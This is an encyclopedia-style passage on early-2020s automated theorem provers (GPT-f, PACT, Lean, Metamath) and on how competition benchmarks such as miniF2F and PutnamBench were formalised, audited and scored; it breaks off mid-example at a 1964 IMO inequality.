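# Neural and symbolic theorem provers of the early 2020s and their results on competition mathematics

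## What a machine-checked proof is and how a program can look for one

In automated theorem proving, a field of computer science that dates from the 1950s, researchers build programs to find mathematical proofs. Between 2020 and 2024, they developed a new approach in which language models, neural networks trained to predict text, wrote proofs in a form that a second program could check step by step. The main tests were two collections of competition problems. *miniF2F* (Zheng, Han and Polu, 2021) contains 488 school and olympiad problems, half of them for testing, and the better systems of the period solved 30 to 40% of that half. *PutnamBench* (Tsoukalas, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested seven provers on problems from the Putnam, the leading undergraduate competition in North America, and together they solved 6 of 640. These scores don't show what provers can do now. By 25 August 2026, a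 single program, Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover*, had written machine-checked proofs for all 672 problems in the enlarged PutnamBench.

A published proof leaves many of its steps to the reader. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one in which every step has been traced back to the foundations of mathematics and the basic laws of logic. There are far too many steps to do this by hand, so mathematicians use a proof assistant, a program in which they write theorems and proofs as code. The provers of the early 2020s worked mainly with the proof assistants Metamath, Lean, Isabelle and Coq. Coq's renaming to Rocq was completed with version 9.0 (Rocq Prover, 2025), but the papers of the period use the old name.

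Every proof assistant has a library of definitions and already proved theorems, which a new proof can cite instead of starting from the axioms. To take Hales's example, an argument that needs the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality can cite the version in mathlib, Lean's main library. A theorem or hypothesis that a step relies on is called a premise. The library is also the main source of training examples for a language model, and in the early 2020s it was small. Mathlib held about 27,000 theorems when Lample, Lachaux and colleagues (2022) trained their prover on it in *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving*, and it now holds nearly 300,000.

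### What the kernel guarantees

Proof assistants are big programs, so they have bugs. Lean and Coq limit the harm by relying on a kernel, a small part of the program that accepts or rejects finished proofs. The rest of the software turns the user's input into a proof term, a complete record of the argument in a minimal core language, and the kernel checks that this term proves the stated theorem. According to the Rocq Prover manual, the user's commands serve only to build the term. The search for a proof can therefore be arbitrarily complicated or unreliable. To believe the proof, one has to trust only the checker, a property that *What is the kernel?*, an introduction to Lean's checker, calls the de Bruijn criterion.

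Isabelle achieves much the same result in a different way. *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026) explains that the programming language itself prevents any code outside the kernel from creating a theorem. Every theorem must therefore come from the kernel's rules of inference, so there is no need to store a proof term and check it afterwards. Metamath is simpler than any of the others, and a few hundred lines of code are enough for a checker.

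Automatic checking made proof assistants attractive to people who build language models. If a model fails ninety-nine times and its hundredth attempt passes the kernel, that attempt is a proof, and no human has to grade it. Proofs in ordinary language have no such test, and benchmarks of informal mathematics usually compare only the final answer with a key. The kernel also separates valid proofs from failed attempts with little effort, so researchers could use the valid ones as new training data for the model.

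Machine checking guarantees that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means what its writer intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a Lean statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. The false statement still compiles because it is well formed, but any attempted proof of it would fail to compile. A formal statement that differs from the intended problem is called a misformalisation, and in a benchmark it can make a problem impossible or far too easy.

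Users of Lean also have to watch for the keyword "sorry", which stands in for a missing proof. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on, since an unfinished proof appears in that list as an extra axiom. Kernels can also have bugs. In July 2026, a false "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, written with AI assistance, got past both Lean's kernel and an independent checker. The developers pushed a fix an hour after the bug report (de Moura, 2026, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*). The exploit sent a malformed definition directly to the kernel, which ordinary tactic proofs do not do, so it gives no reason to doubt the early provers' results. Lean now ships with four additional kernels, one of which has a formal proof of its own consistency (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*).

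### One proof, state by state

Lample and colleagues illustrate the process with the theorem that, for natural numbers, if n ≤ m, then n + k ≤ m + k. Lean keeps a list of goals, called the proof state. A goal is a statement that still needs a proof, together with the hypotheses available for proving it. A tactic is a command that closes a goal or replaces it with new ones. The proof of this theorem takes four tactics.

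| Tactic | Goals open afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | n + k ≤ m + k, given h₀: n ≤ m |
| `induction k` | (1) n + 0 ≤ m + 0, given h₀; (2) n + (k + 1) ≤ m + (k + 1), given k_ih: n + k ≤ m + k |
| `exact h₀` | n + (k + 1) ≤ m + (k + 1), given k_ih |
| `rw nat.succ_le_succ_iff` | n + k ≤ m + k, given k_ih |
| `exact k_ih` | none |

The first tactic starts a proof by induction on k, which splits the goal in two. Goal (1) is the case k = 0. Since n + 0 is n, the hypothesis h₀ proves it, and `exact` tells Lean to use that hypothesis. In goal (2), the claim is assumed for some k (Lean names this assumption k_ih, for induction hypothesis) and must be proved for k + 1. The tactic `rw` rewrites the goal using a library theorem that a + 1 ≤ b + 1 holds exactly when a ≤ b, which removes the 1 from both sides. The remaining goal is identical to the induction hypothesis, and the last tactic closes it.

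The proof runs backwards, from the theorem towards things already known, and nearly all the provers of the period worked this way. Each step also required a choice, such as deciding on induction, picking k as the variable, or finding the right premise among thousands of names. After every tactic, Lean returns either an error or the new list of goals, which a program can read as easily as a person can. Lample and colleagues had the kernel check each step, because tactics sometimes produce faulty proofs that the kernel has to catch.

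### Four proof assistants

A Lean user could skip the induction and call `linarith`, a tactic for linear inequalities that closes the original goal in one step. The amount of built-in help a proof assistant provides turned out to matter a great deal.

Metamath has only one rule, substitution. A prover chooses a known theorem, replaces its variables so that its conclusion matches the goal, and takes its hypotheses as the new goals. *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving* (Polu and Sutskever, 2020) illustrates this with a proof that 3 + 2 = 5. The proof naturally starts from the theorem that if A = B and B = C, then A = C. The goal fixes A as 3 + 2 and C as 5, but B could be anything. The library's proof takes B to be 4 + 1, which leaves two goals, 3 + 2 = 4 + 1 and 4 + 1 = 5, the second of which is the definition of 5. Because every step is this small, a formal text in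 Metamath is 10 to 20 times as long as the informal original, compared with one to three times in Lean or Coq. Polu and Sutskever still chose Metamath for their prover, GPT-f, because it checks proofs fast and its goals are short and self-contained, which suits a language model.

Lean has tactics that automate routine work: `ring` proves algebraic identities, `norm_num` does numerical calculation, and `nlinarith` extends `linarith` to some nonlinear inequalities. Zheng and colleagues ran the GPT-f method in both Lean and Metamath on the miniF2F test problems. With one attempt per problem, it solved 24.6% in Lean, with proofs averaging 2.5 steps, and 1.3% in Metamath, with proofs averaging 20.3 steps. They hypothesize that Lean's tactics are the main cause of the gap, though the two models had also learned from different libraries. A simple search through a fixed list of 17 tactics, with no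 neural network, solved 18.0% of the Lean problems, which supports their hypothesis. A good part of the early Lean scores therefore probably reflects the work of the people who wrote Lean's tactics.

Isabelle proofs are usually written in a declarative style, in which the text states the intermediate claims. The Lean proof above consists only of commands, so a reader has to replay them to see the goals. One Putnam problem concerns an operation ⋆ with (a ⋆ b) ⋆ a = b for all a and b, and asks for a proof that a ⋆ (b ⋆ a) = b. The Isabelle proof that Tsoukalas and colleagues print states the equation (a ⋆ (b ⋆ a)) ⋆ a = b ⋆ a, justifies it from the hypothesis, and then draws the conclusion. A mathematician who has never used Isabelle can more or less follow it. This style also lets a program outline a proof by writing the claims first and looking for the justifications later. Isabelle has a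 strong tool for finding justifications, Sledgehammer, which passes a goal to outside solvers.

Coq has a similar tool, CoqHammer, but it did worse on the Putnam problems even though it relies on the same solvers. Tsoukalas and colleagues attribute this to Coq's logic, which is more complex than Isabelle's and harder to automate. This difficulty can't be unique to Coq, because Lean's logic is a dialect of the same system, the calculus of inductive constructions. Coq was also at a disadvantage because most of its neural provers were aimed at verifying software and miniF2F had no Coq version.

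### Why the search is hard

The kernel rejects every wrong proof, but there are far too many possible proofs for a program to try them all. GPT-f sampled 32 tactics for each goal it examined, and following up all 32 at each of ten successive steps would mean about 10¹⁵ sequences. Unlike the legal moves in a chess position, the possible tactics can't be fully listed, because a tactic is a piece of text that can contain any mathematical expression. If every sampled tactic fails, as Lample and colleagues point out, the prover has no indication of where to look next. A tactic that works may split the goal into several, and the original goal is proved only when all of them are.

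A tactic often needs an expression that does not appear in the problem. One miniF2F problem asks for a proof that ab ≤ 1 whenever a² + b² = 2. `nlinarith` fails on its own but succeeds when given a few extra premises, including (a − b)² ≥ 0, which implies 2ab ≤ a² + b² = 2. GPT-f supplied these premises, and it had to come up with the difference a − b itself because the problem does not contain it. The middle term 4 + 1 in the Metamath proof is a similar invention, and so is a lemma, an intermediate theorem that someone must think of and then prove.

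When a proof step requires a prover to invent a term, a wrong choice can leave a goal that has no proof. Problem B1 of the 1988 Putnam asks for a proof that for all integers a, b ≥ 2 there are positive integers x, y, z with ab = xy + xz + yz + 1. The prover has to name a witness, meaning specific values for x, y and z. COPRA, a prover that queries the general language model GPT-4, first chose 1, 1 and ab − 1 when it worked on the problem in Coq. Those values make the right-hand side 2ab, so the goal becomes ab = 2ab, which is false. The proof assistant raises no error, because the tactic was legal and nothing marks the new goal as unprovable. COPRA backtracked and chose 1, a − 1 and b − 1, after which the rest was routine algebra. In a longer proof, a program can use most of its computation on goals that have no proof. Some provers therefore include a value model, a learned estimate of how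 likely a goal is to be provable.

### The kinds of prover, and how to count their successes

Systems of the period handled these difficulties in different ways. A step prover combines a language model that proposes the next tactic with a search over the resulting goals. Some step provers also use expert iteration, which alternates between searching for proofs and retraining the model on the ones found. A hammer, such as Sledgehammer, selects premises, translates the goal for external solvers and rebuilds their answer as a checked proof. A sketch-based prover uses a language model to turn an informal proof into a formal outline with gaps, then passes the gaps to a hammer or similar tool. A general language model such as GPT-4 can write a whole proof from a prompt with a few examples, and in some systems it receives the error messages and tries again.

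Researchers usually reported results as pass@n, the share of problems solved when the prover gets n attempts at each. Suppose a prover makes eight attempts at each of four problems, and 8, 3, 1 and 0 of them succeed. It has solved three of the four problems at least once, so its pass@8 is 75%. Its pass@1 is the average success rate of a single attempt, which is 12 out of 32, or 37.5%. The gap between the two depends on how much the outcome varies between attempts at the same problem. It was modest for GPT-f in Lean, which scored 24.6% at pass@1 and 29.2% at pass@8.

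What counts as one attempt varies widely. For a general model that writes whole proofs, it is one piece of text. For GPT-f on miniF2F, it was an entire search that examined up to 128 goals and sampled 16 tactics at each, for a maximum of about 2,000 tactics. COPRA's single attempt on each Putnam problem allowed 60 queries to GPT-4. A pass@1 result in one paper can therefore take far more computation than a pass@10 result in another.

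## How competition problems become formal tests

Competition organisers write their problems in English, and someone has to translate each one into Lean, Isabelle or Coq before a program can try to prove it. The translation can make a problem easier or harder than the original, so a pass rate depends on the problems as well as on the prover. Most errors in benchmarks also come from the translation.

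### The make-up of miniF2F

Zheng and colleagues formalised the miniF2F problems by hand. Each statement took about 15 minutes for someone trained in a proof assistant, though not necessarily an expert, and a reviewer needed about half that time. "F2F" stands for "formal-to-formal" because the program receives a formal statement and must return a formal proof, so it never has to interpret the English. Zheng and colleagues grouped the problems by type and difficulty before splitting them at random into test and validation halves, so both halves have the same composition.

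| Source | Problems in each half |
|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) | 20 |
| AIME | 15 |
| AMC | 45 |
| MATH dataset, algebra | 70 |
| MATH dataset, number theory | 60 |
| Custom (18 algebra, 8 number theory, 8 induction) | 34 |
| Total | 244 |

The AMC is a series of multiple-choice contests for American school students, and the AIME is a harder exam for those who do well in it. MATH is a collection of 12,500 school problems in English, graded from level 1 to level 5. The custom problems come from school and undergraduate material.

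MATH and the custom problems make up 164 of the 244 problems in the test half of miniF2F, or about two-thirds, and 75 of these come from the three easier levels of MATH. One miniF2F problem is to prove that 1·3³ + 2·3² + 2·3 + 2 = 53, which is a single calculation. Another is to show that (x + 4)² + (y − 3)² = 5² follows from x² + 8x + y² − 6y = 0, which only requires multiplying out the brackets. A score of 40% on the test half is 98 problems, so a prover could reach it without solving anything from the AMC, the AIME or the IMO.

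### PutnamBench, FIMO and ProofNet

The Putnam is a much harder source. Students get six hours for twelve problems, and the median score is usually zero out of 120. Tsoukalas and colleagues, a team of two doctoral students, five undergraduates and their supervisor, formalised 640 problems from exams since 1962 in both Lean and Isabelle, and 412 of them in Coq as well. Each statement took about 25 minutes to write, longer than in miniF2F because the writer often had to search the library for definitions, and a second person spent about 10 minutes checking it. All 1,692 statements took nearly 1,000 hours of work.

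The largest topics are algebra, with 253 problems, and analysis, with 226. Number theory has 107, geometry 68, linear algebra 51, abstract algebra 28, combinatorics 26, probability 9 and set theory 8. The counts add up to more than the total of 640 because many problems belong to several topics. The problems cover limits, integrals, matrices and groups, which are almost entirely absent from miniF2F.

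Liu, Shen and colleagues (2023) built *FIMO*, a smaller collection, from the IMO shortlist, the roughly 30 candidates from which each year's exam is chosen. They wanted more IMO material than miniF2F offered, since only 40 of its 488 problems came from the IMO. To save labour, they had GPT-4 draft the Lean statements, with up to five attempts per problem. Between attempts, it received Lean's error messages and comments from human experts. Of the 245 problems, 149 ended up with acceptable statements, 89 in algebra and 60 in number theory. FIMO therefore contains only the shortlist problems that GPT-4 managed to formalise, which may not be typical of the whole list.

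ProofNet consists of 371 exercises from undergraduate textbooks in subjects such as analysis, algebra and topology. It covers some of the same mathematics as PutnamBench, but textbook exercises usually apply the theory of one chapter, while a Putnam problem often needs ideas from several fields.

### Giving away the answer

A theorem is a claim, so it can't have the form "find all x such that…". The simplest solution is to write the answer into the statement. Problem 5 of the 1997 IMO asks for all pairs of positive integers with x^(y²) = y^x. In miniF2F, this becomes the theorem that any such pair is (1, 1), (16, 2) or (27, 3). A contestant had to find the pair (27, 3), but the prover is given it. Zheng and colleagues acknowledged that this can make an exercise much easier and complicates comparisons with humans.

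MiniF2F formalises only the correct option of a multiple-choice question. One AMC problem is to find the maximum of A·M·C + A·M + M·C + C·A, where A, M and C are nonnegative integers with sum 12. The answer is 112, and the miniF2F theorem is that the expression is at most 112. The prover doesn't have to find this number, or even show that the expression reaches it, as it does when A = M = C = 4.

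About 60% of Putnam problems ask for an answer as well as a proof. Tsoukalas and colleagues kept the answer separate from the theorem, so that a tester can either supply it or leave it for the prover to find. Problem B5 of 2008 asks for all continuously differentiable functions f from the reals to the reals such that, for every rational number q, f(q) is rational and has the same denominator as q. In ordinary notation, the Lean version has two parts:

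- **Answer:** S is the set of all functions x + n and −x + n, where n is an integer.
- **Theorem:** for every function f, f satisfies the condition if and only if f belongs to S.

If the tester deletes the first part, the prover has to propose its own S before it can prove the theorem. The "if and only if" also makes the theorem more demanding than miniF2F's version of the 1997 IMO problem, because the prover must show that every function in S is a solution.

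A prover that supplies its own answer could cheat by repeating the question. It could define S as "the set of all functions that satisfy the condition", which would make the theorem true by definition. Lean users noticed this soon after Tsoukalas and colleagues announced PutnamBench on the Lean community's chat forum in July 2024. One of them, Adam Topaz, showed that the same trick works for the Riemann hypothesis. If the answer is defined as the hypothesis itself, Lean accepts a proof that the two are equivalent. For true-or-false questions, a tester can require the literal word True or False, but nobody had a general rule for what counts as a proper answer. The problem didn't affect the 2024 results because Tsoukalas and colleagues filled in the correct answer before every test, so those results measure the easier task of proving an answer that is already given.

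A later experiment gives some idea of how much the answers help. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) corrected miniF2F and published two versions, one that gives the answers and one that restores the IMO and AMC problems to their competition form. Five provers from 2024 and 2025 solved 1.7 to 3.7 percentage points fewer test problems in the competition version. The largest drop was nine problems, but only 65 of the 244 test problems come from those two competitions.

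### Subjects that are hard to formalise

The choice of subjects also affects difficulty. Zheng and colleagues wanted problems that most proof assistants could express, which favoured algebra, number theory and inequalities over geometry and combinatorics. They also dropped word problems when most of the work was translating the words. Liu and colleagues followed their example and left out the geometry and combinatorics sections of the IMO shortlist, which make up about half of each year's problems.

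PutnamBench covers more, but gaps in the libraries still affect it. Lean had too little Euclidean geometry for most of the Putnam's geometry problems, although Coq had a large geometry library. Probability problems can be stated, but often only with heavy theory that a student would never use. On the day of the release, Eric Wieser, a Lean developer, opened a PutnamBench problem and realised that mathlib had no theorem for the area of a triangle. When a proof needs theory that the library lacks, a program would first have to build it, so a problem can be much harder in Lean than on paper.

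### Errors that make a problem impossible

Some misformalisations make a theorem false, and then no prover can solve it.

In one miniF2F problem, the cube root of r and its reciprocal add up to 3, and the goal is to prove that r³ + 1/r³ = 5778. The formal version writes the cube root as r^(1/3). For negative r, mathlib defines this as the real part of a complex cube root, so (−8)^(1/3) is 1 rather than the −2 found in school textbooks. If r = −(3 + √5)³, then r^(1/3) in mathlib is (3 + √5)/2, or about 2.618, and its reciprocal is about 0.382, so the two add up to 3 as required. But r³ + 1/r³ is negative, so it can't be 5778. Ospanov and colleagues proved in Lean that the original statement fails for a negative r. After they fixed the statement, it was solved by a prover that had always failed on the original.

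Subtraction causes similar trouble. Lean's natural numbers include no negatives, so 2 − 3 is 0. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, give an example from a later collection called FormalMath. M is the set of numbers a² + 1 and N is the set of numbers b² − 4b + 5, for positive integers a and b, and the claim is that N contains M. The number 2 is in M, and it is in N because b = 3 gives 9 − 12 + 5 = 2. In Lean, 9 − 12 is 0, so b = 3 gives 5. No other b gives 2 either, so the Lean version of the claim is false. FIMO's method ran the same risk. Liu and colleagues print a problem about sums a − b + c − d + e of integers, but GPT-4's Lean statement was about natural numbers, even after a human had corrected it.

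Impossible problems lower every prover's score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran two recent provers on 20 statements from four benchmarks, all with mechanically proven faults. Neither prover solved any of them. After the statements were repaired by hand, one prover solved three and the other solved two.

### Errors that make a problem easy

Other errors leave little or nothing to prove. If a statement's hypotheses contradict each other, for instance, any conclusion follows from them. In problem A5 of the 2013 Putnam, contestants had to show that if a weighted sum of triangle areas is never negative for points in the plane, it is never negative for points in space. Wieser noticed that PutnamBench's version measured the triangles in space by their volume, which is zero for a flat figure, so the sum was always zero and the conclusion was trivial. The maintainers switched to a two-dimensional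 measure, but in March 2025 another user, Joseph Myers, pointed out that it used the wrong notion of distance and still didn't give the ordinary area.

More often, a formal statement is easier than the original because it omits part of the problem. Problem 6 of the 1983 IMO asks for a proof of an inequality about the sides of a triangle and for the cases where equality occurs, but miniF2F includes only the inequality. When Ospanov and colleagues restored the second part, a 2025 prover that had solved the shorter version failed.

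Ospanov and colleagues corrected more than 300 of miniF2F's 488 Lean statements. Sixteen were impossible to prove, 13 of them in the test half. Another 85 test statements were simpler than the original competition problems, 45 of them "excessively" so. Not all of these were mistakes in the usual sense. In one AIME problem, the formal statement assumed that the denominators of some fractions were not zero. A mathematician would take this for granted, but they removed the assumption as unwarranted help.

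Overall, the faults had raised scores. The five provers did 5 to 10 points worse on the repaired test set, even with the answers still supplied. The weakest had solved 21 of the 45 oversimplified problems, but solved only 10 of the faithful versions. The early provers probably benefited too, but the size of the effect is uncertain because they used the original Lean 3 statements or Isabelle, while Ospanov and colleagues repaired a version for Lean 4, the successor to Lean 3. Several versions of miniF2F with different corrections are in circulation, and as Ammanamanchi and colleagues complain, papers often don't identify the version used.

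Auditors make mistakes too. Ammanamanchi and colleagues' main example of a missing hypothesis is a ProofNet exercise about a linear map on a finite-dimensional space, whose Lean version leaves out "finite-dimensional". They say the theorem needs this condition, but it holds for every vector space, since every subspace has a complement (by the axiom of choice, which mathlib uses freely). The Lean statement is therefore a true generalization of the exercise.

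### Two years of repairs to PutnamBench

Tsoukalas and colleagues had a second person check every statement, but the team had not written proofs, and proving a statement is one of the best ways to find out that it is wrong. Within half an hour of the announcement, a Lean user named David Renshaw questioned the paper's showcase example, the 2008 problem about denominators. The first version of the formal statement defined the condition on f in the theorem's list of variables. Lean treats a definition there as only a default value, so the theorem covered every possible condition on f, not just the intended one, and was false. Topaz found the same mistake in a 1988 problem. A handful of other statements had errors caused by a Lean setting that silently turns an undeclared name into a new variable. The team fixed errors as people reported them, and by March 2025 it was thanking eight outside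 contributors.

Some errors remained even after this. During its complete run in August 2026, Logical Intelligence's Aleph prover had both the English problems and the Lean statements, and it proposed corrections where the two didn't match, in 28 of the 672 problems (4%). The company checked each correction by hand, and the maintainers accepted all of them. The company doesn't say how many of the 28 formalisations had been impossible and how many too easy.

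Such errors can't explain the low scores of 2024. If all 28 statements had been impossible to prove and had been part of the original benchmark, the provers would have solved 6 of 612 provable problems instead of 6 of 640, which is about 1% either way. Errors matter much more when scores are close to 100%, because a single false statement makes a perfect score impossible.

### Solutions that models may have seen

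Language models are trained on vast amounts of text, which may include a test's problems and their solutions. This is called contamination, and it is a clear concern for competition mathematics because solutions to past IMO and Putnam problems are available in books and online. If a model has memorized the key step of a solution, producing the answer takes far less ingenuity than it would for a student seeing the problem for the first time.

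Tsoukalas and colleagues replied that a prover has to produce a formal proof, and no formal proofs of their problems existed. They searched the main repositories for Lean, Isabelle and Coq and found no matching theorems. They decided not to publish any proofs with the benchmark, but conceded that a model might benefit indirectly from informal solutions.

For the 2024 results, this reply is convincing, because whatever the models remembered helped them with only a handful of problems. It is weaker for a prover that is good at translating, since a remembered informal solution may be most of what it needs. It also doesn't apply to miniF2F, which was released with some formal proofs alongside the statements and was open to contributions of more. A later public version added an informal proof for every problem. Many developers also trained their provers on the validation half, so only the test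 half could still be a clean test.

In May 2025, Ralph Furman, a participant in the PutnamBench discussion, tried to distinguish memory from reasoning by giving several general models Problem B1 of 1988, which asks for x, y and z with ab = xy + xz + yz + 1. All of them quickly produced the right values, but only one showed how it reached them, which suggests that the others had memorized the solution. When Furman reworded the problem and removed its name, most models worked through it step by step, and all but one still got it right.

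## Step provers: predicting one tactic at a time

GPT-f, which Polu and Sutskever built for Metamath in 2020, established the basic design of step provers. Later ones kept that design but used Lean instead of Metamath, trained on more data or gave the model more input.

### Three million examples from one library

Metamath's main library has about 38,000 theorems. Polu and Sutskever split their proofs into single steps, which gave about 3 million pairs of a goal and the proof step applied to it. They wrote each pair as a line of text, goal first, and trained the model to complete the line. They set aside about 1,000 theorems for validation during development and another 1,000 for the final test.

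A Metamath step consists of a known theorem and the expressions that replace its variables. MetaGen-IL, the best prover before GPT-f, used three small networks, one to rate goals, one to choose the theorem and one to fill in the variables. GPT-f uses one network of 774 million parameters to write the whole step as a single string. Because the output is free text, the model can fill a variable with an expression that appears nowhere in the goal, such as the 4 + 1 in the proof that 3 + 2 = 5.

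Before it was trained on these examples, the model learned to predict text in a stage called pre-training. The text came first from ordinary web pages and then from WebMath, a mixture of computer code, mathematics papers and posts from a mathematics forum.

Metamath has no tactic for arithmetic, so adding two nine-digit numbers takes 48 steps on average. Polu and Sutskever wrote a program that generates proofs of such routine facts and added 400 of these proofs to the training data, including 100 for addition. The model then proved 76 of 100 new additions, up from 12. It proved only 32 of 100 divisions, although the training data included just as many examples of division as of addition.

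### Which goal comes next

GPT-f keeps a queue of open goals, which starts with only the theorem. It takes the first goal in the queue and samples 32 tactics for it from the model. It drops duplicates and invalid tactics, applies the rest and adds the resulting goals to the queue. Each such cycle is called an expansion, and the search stops after 128 expansions if it hasn't found a proof.

The order of the queue determines which goals get those 128 expansions. The model assigns a probability to every tactic it writes. GPT-f scores a goal by adding the logarithms of the probabilities of all the tactics that led to it from the theorem, and it expands the goal with the highest total first. (Polu and Sutskever refer to the lowest total, which is equivalent if the sign of each logarithm is reversed.) Always expanding the most promising open goal is called best-first search.

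Multiplying probabilities ranks goals in the same order as adding their logarithms, so the example below uses products. In it, the probabilities are invented and the model finds only one or two working tactics per goal.

| Expansion | Goal | Tactics that work | Queue afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the theorem | a (0.5) leaves P; b (0.3) leaves Q and R | P 0.50; Q 0.30; R 0.30 |
| 2 | P | c (0.5) leaves S; d (0.2) leaves T | Q 0.30; R 0.30; S 0.25; T 0.10 |
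| 3 | Q | e (0.9) closes it | R 0.30; S 0.25; T 0.10 |
| 4 | R | f (0.4) leaves U | S 0.25; U 0.12; T 0.10 |
| 5 | S | g (0.8) closes it | the theorem has a proof |

The search took five expansions to find the three-step proof a, c, g. After the second expansion, the program left the branch that led to the proof and went back to Q and R, because their score of 0.30 was higher than S's 0.25. Closing Q didn't help, because tactic b also requires a proof of R.

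As Polu and Sutskever point out, this rule favours breadth over depth. Each step multiplies a goal's score by a number below 1, so deeper goals tend to come later in the queue. If the model gives each of five successive tactics a probability of 0.7, the resulting goal scores only 0.17 and comes after an untried goal that is one step from the theorem and scores 0.2. The rule also disfavours long tactics, because a tactic's probability is the product of the probabilities of the pieces of text that make it up.

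A value model changes the order in which the search expands goals. Polu and Sutskever ran GPT-f on the training theorems, labelled each goal by whether the search had proved it, and trained the same network to predict the label. The search then ranked goals by their predicted chance of success instead of the sum of logarithms. When a tactic leaves several goals, GPT-f multiplies their chances, because all of them need proofs. Suppose the estimates in the example are 0.9 for Q, 0.05 for R and 0.8 for S. Q and R each score 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045, so the search expands S before them and can finish after three expansions.

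### How GPT-f reached 56%

In the final test, GPT-f proved 56.22% of the held-out Metamath theorems, compared with 21.16% for MetaGen-IL. The next table shows its score on the validation theorems after each addition Polu and Sutskever made.

| Version | Theorems proved |
|---|---|
| MetaGen-IL | 21.16% |
| GPT-f with 160 million parameters, no pre-training | 28.96% |
| 774 million parameters | 31.58% |
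| Pre-training on web pages and WebMath | 42.56% |
| Two rounds of training with a value model | 47.21% |
| 32 attempts of 256 expansions, instead of 4 of 128 | 56.50% |

Pre-training made the biggest difference, at 11 points, and 8 of these came from training on ordinary web pages, before any training on WebMath. Polu and Sutskever suspect that the model learned features that carry over to formal reasoning, though they acknowledge that many of these may be shallow and concern only syntax.

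The value model accounts for most of the gain in its row. When Polu and Sutskever retrained the model on newly found proofs but left out the value model, the score rose only to 43.15%.

More computation at test time added 9 points without further training. Doubling the attempts from 2 to 4 added 4.4 points, but doubling them from 16 to 32 added only 2.5. Even with only four attempts per theorem, the searches took about 1,000 hours of GPU time for roughly 1,000 theorems. A network with 1.5 billion parameters did no better than the one with 774 million.

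Metamath's maintainers accepted 23 of GPT-f's proofs into the library because they were shorter than the existing human proofs. As far as Polu and Sutskever knew, no deep learning system had contributed to a formal library before.

### PACT: more examples from the same proofs

Lean offered stronger tactics but far fewer examples. When Han, Rute and colleagues moved GPT-f to Lean in *Proof Artifact Co-training for Theorem Proving with Language Models* (2021), they could extract only about 128,000 human-written tactic steps. A large model soon memorises a dataset of that size and then gets worse on new theorems.

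Their remedy, PACT, gets more training examples from the proof terms that Lean's kernel checks. For example, one theorem says that for integers a and b, if a ≠ b, then a − b ≠ 0. The human proof has three tactics, so it gives three training examples. The proof term is a nested expression, and if a program removes any part of it, Lean can compute exactly what the missing part has to prove. Removing one part leaves the goal a = b, given that a − b = 0. This gives the model a new training example, in which it must produce the removed part from the goal.

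Han and colleagues went through every part of every proof term in this way and gave the model nine kinds of task. These included predicting the next lemma, writing out the whole missing part, deciding whether that part used a given premise, and predicting the theorem's name. This produced more than 20 million extra examples, which they mixed with the tactic steps during training.

Han and colleagues tested a model with 837 million parameters on 3,071 held-out theorems from mathlib, allowing ten minutes for each. The model proved 32.2% when trained on tactic steps alone and 48.4% when trained with PACT, which adds data from proof terms. The extra data might have helped simply by making memorisation harder, so they also tried dropout, which discourages memorisation by switching off random parts of a network during training. Dropout without the extra data gave only 33.6%, so the model trained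 with PACT must have learned something useful from the proof terms.

The 48.4% may still overstate how well the prover would do on new mathematics, because the test theorems were selected at random and many have similar theorems in the training data. In the five weeks after Han and colleagues collected their data, mathlib gained 2,807 theorems, many of them routine facts about new definitions. The model proved 37.1% of these new theorems. A search through a fixed list of tactics, with no neural network, proved 21.8% of them, compared with 9.9% of the original test set, so the model's lead shrank from 38 points to 15. Contamination had a smaller effect, as the score fell by one point when Han and colleagues removed 755 test theorems whose names appeared, or might have appeared, in the pre-training text.

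### The first scores on miniF2F

Library theorems are a friendly test for a model trained on the same library. Zheng and colleagues gave the competition problems of miniF2F to GPT-f in both Metamath and Lean, and to the fixed list of tactics. These are the results on the test half:

| Prover | One attempt | Eight attempts | Average steps per proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-f in Metamath | 1.3% | 1.6% | 20.3 |
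| Fixed list of Lean tactics | 18.0% | – | 1.8 |
| GPT-f with PACT in Lean | 24.6% | 29.2% | 2.5 |

The fixed-list method is called the tidy baseline, after a similar mathlib tactic. It uses the same kind of queue as GPT-f, but it tries the same 17 tactics on every proof state instead of getting suggestions from a model. Thirteen of these are general commands, such as simplifying everything or looking for a hypothesis that matches the goal. Zheng and colleagues added four for algebra and arithmetic, `nlinarith`, `linarith`, `ring_nf` and `norm_num`, which the program tries first.

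One pass through the list on the original statement solved 23 of the 244 problems, so almost a tenth of the test half needed only a single stock command. Eight expansions solved 44 problems (18%), and raising the limit to 128 solved no more. The language model solved 24.6% with one attempt. That is only 7 points more than the list, or 11 points more with eight attempts, a much smaller advantage than 24.6% alone suggests.

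Lean GPT-f solved mostly the easier problems. Of the problems from the MATH dataset, it solved 18 of the 25 at level 1 but only 5 of the 30 at level 5.

Zheng and colleagues also compared Lean GPT-f with GPT-3, a larger general model. Lean GPT-f proved 51.4% of the algebra problems in their sample, while GPT-3 had answered 6.0% of MATH's algebra problems in English. The comparison, which they present as a rough measure of the benefit of working in a formal system, exaggerates that benefit because GPT-3 had to find answers that the Lean theorems already contain.

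### Hints for a built-in tactic

The model's contribution is visible in the problems that GPT-f solved but the fixed list of tactics did not. For example, its whole proof that ab ≤ 1 when a² + b² = 2 is one call to `nlinarith` with three hints, of which only (a − b)² ≥ 0 is needed. The model supplied this square, and the tactic did the algebra. In Metamath, the same model would have had to write out every rearrangement as a separate step, and it failed.

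The same division of labour could handle much harder inequalities. Problem 2 of the 1964 IMO asks for a proof that if a, b and c are the sides of a triangle, then

a²(b + c − a) + b²(c + a − b) + c²(a + b − c) ≤ 3abc.

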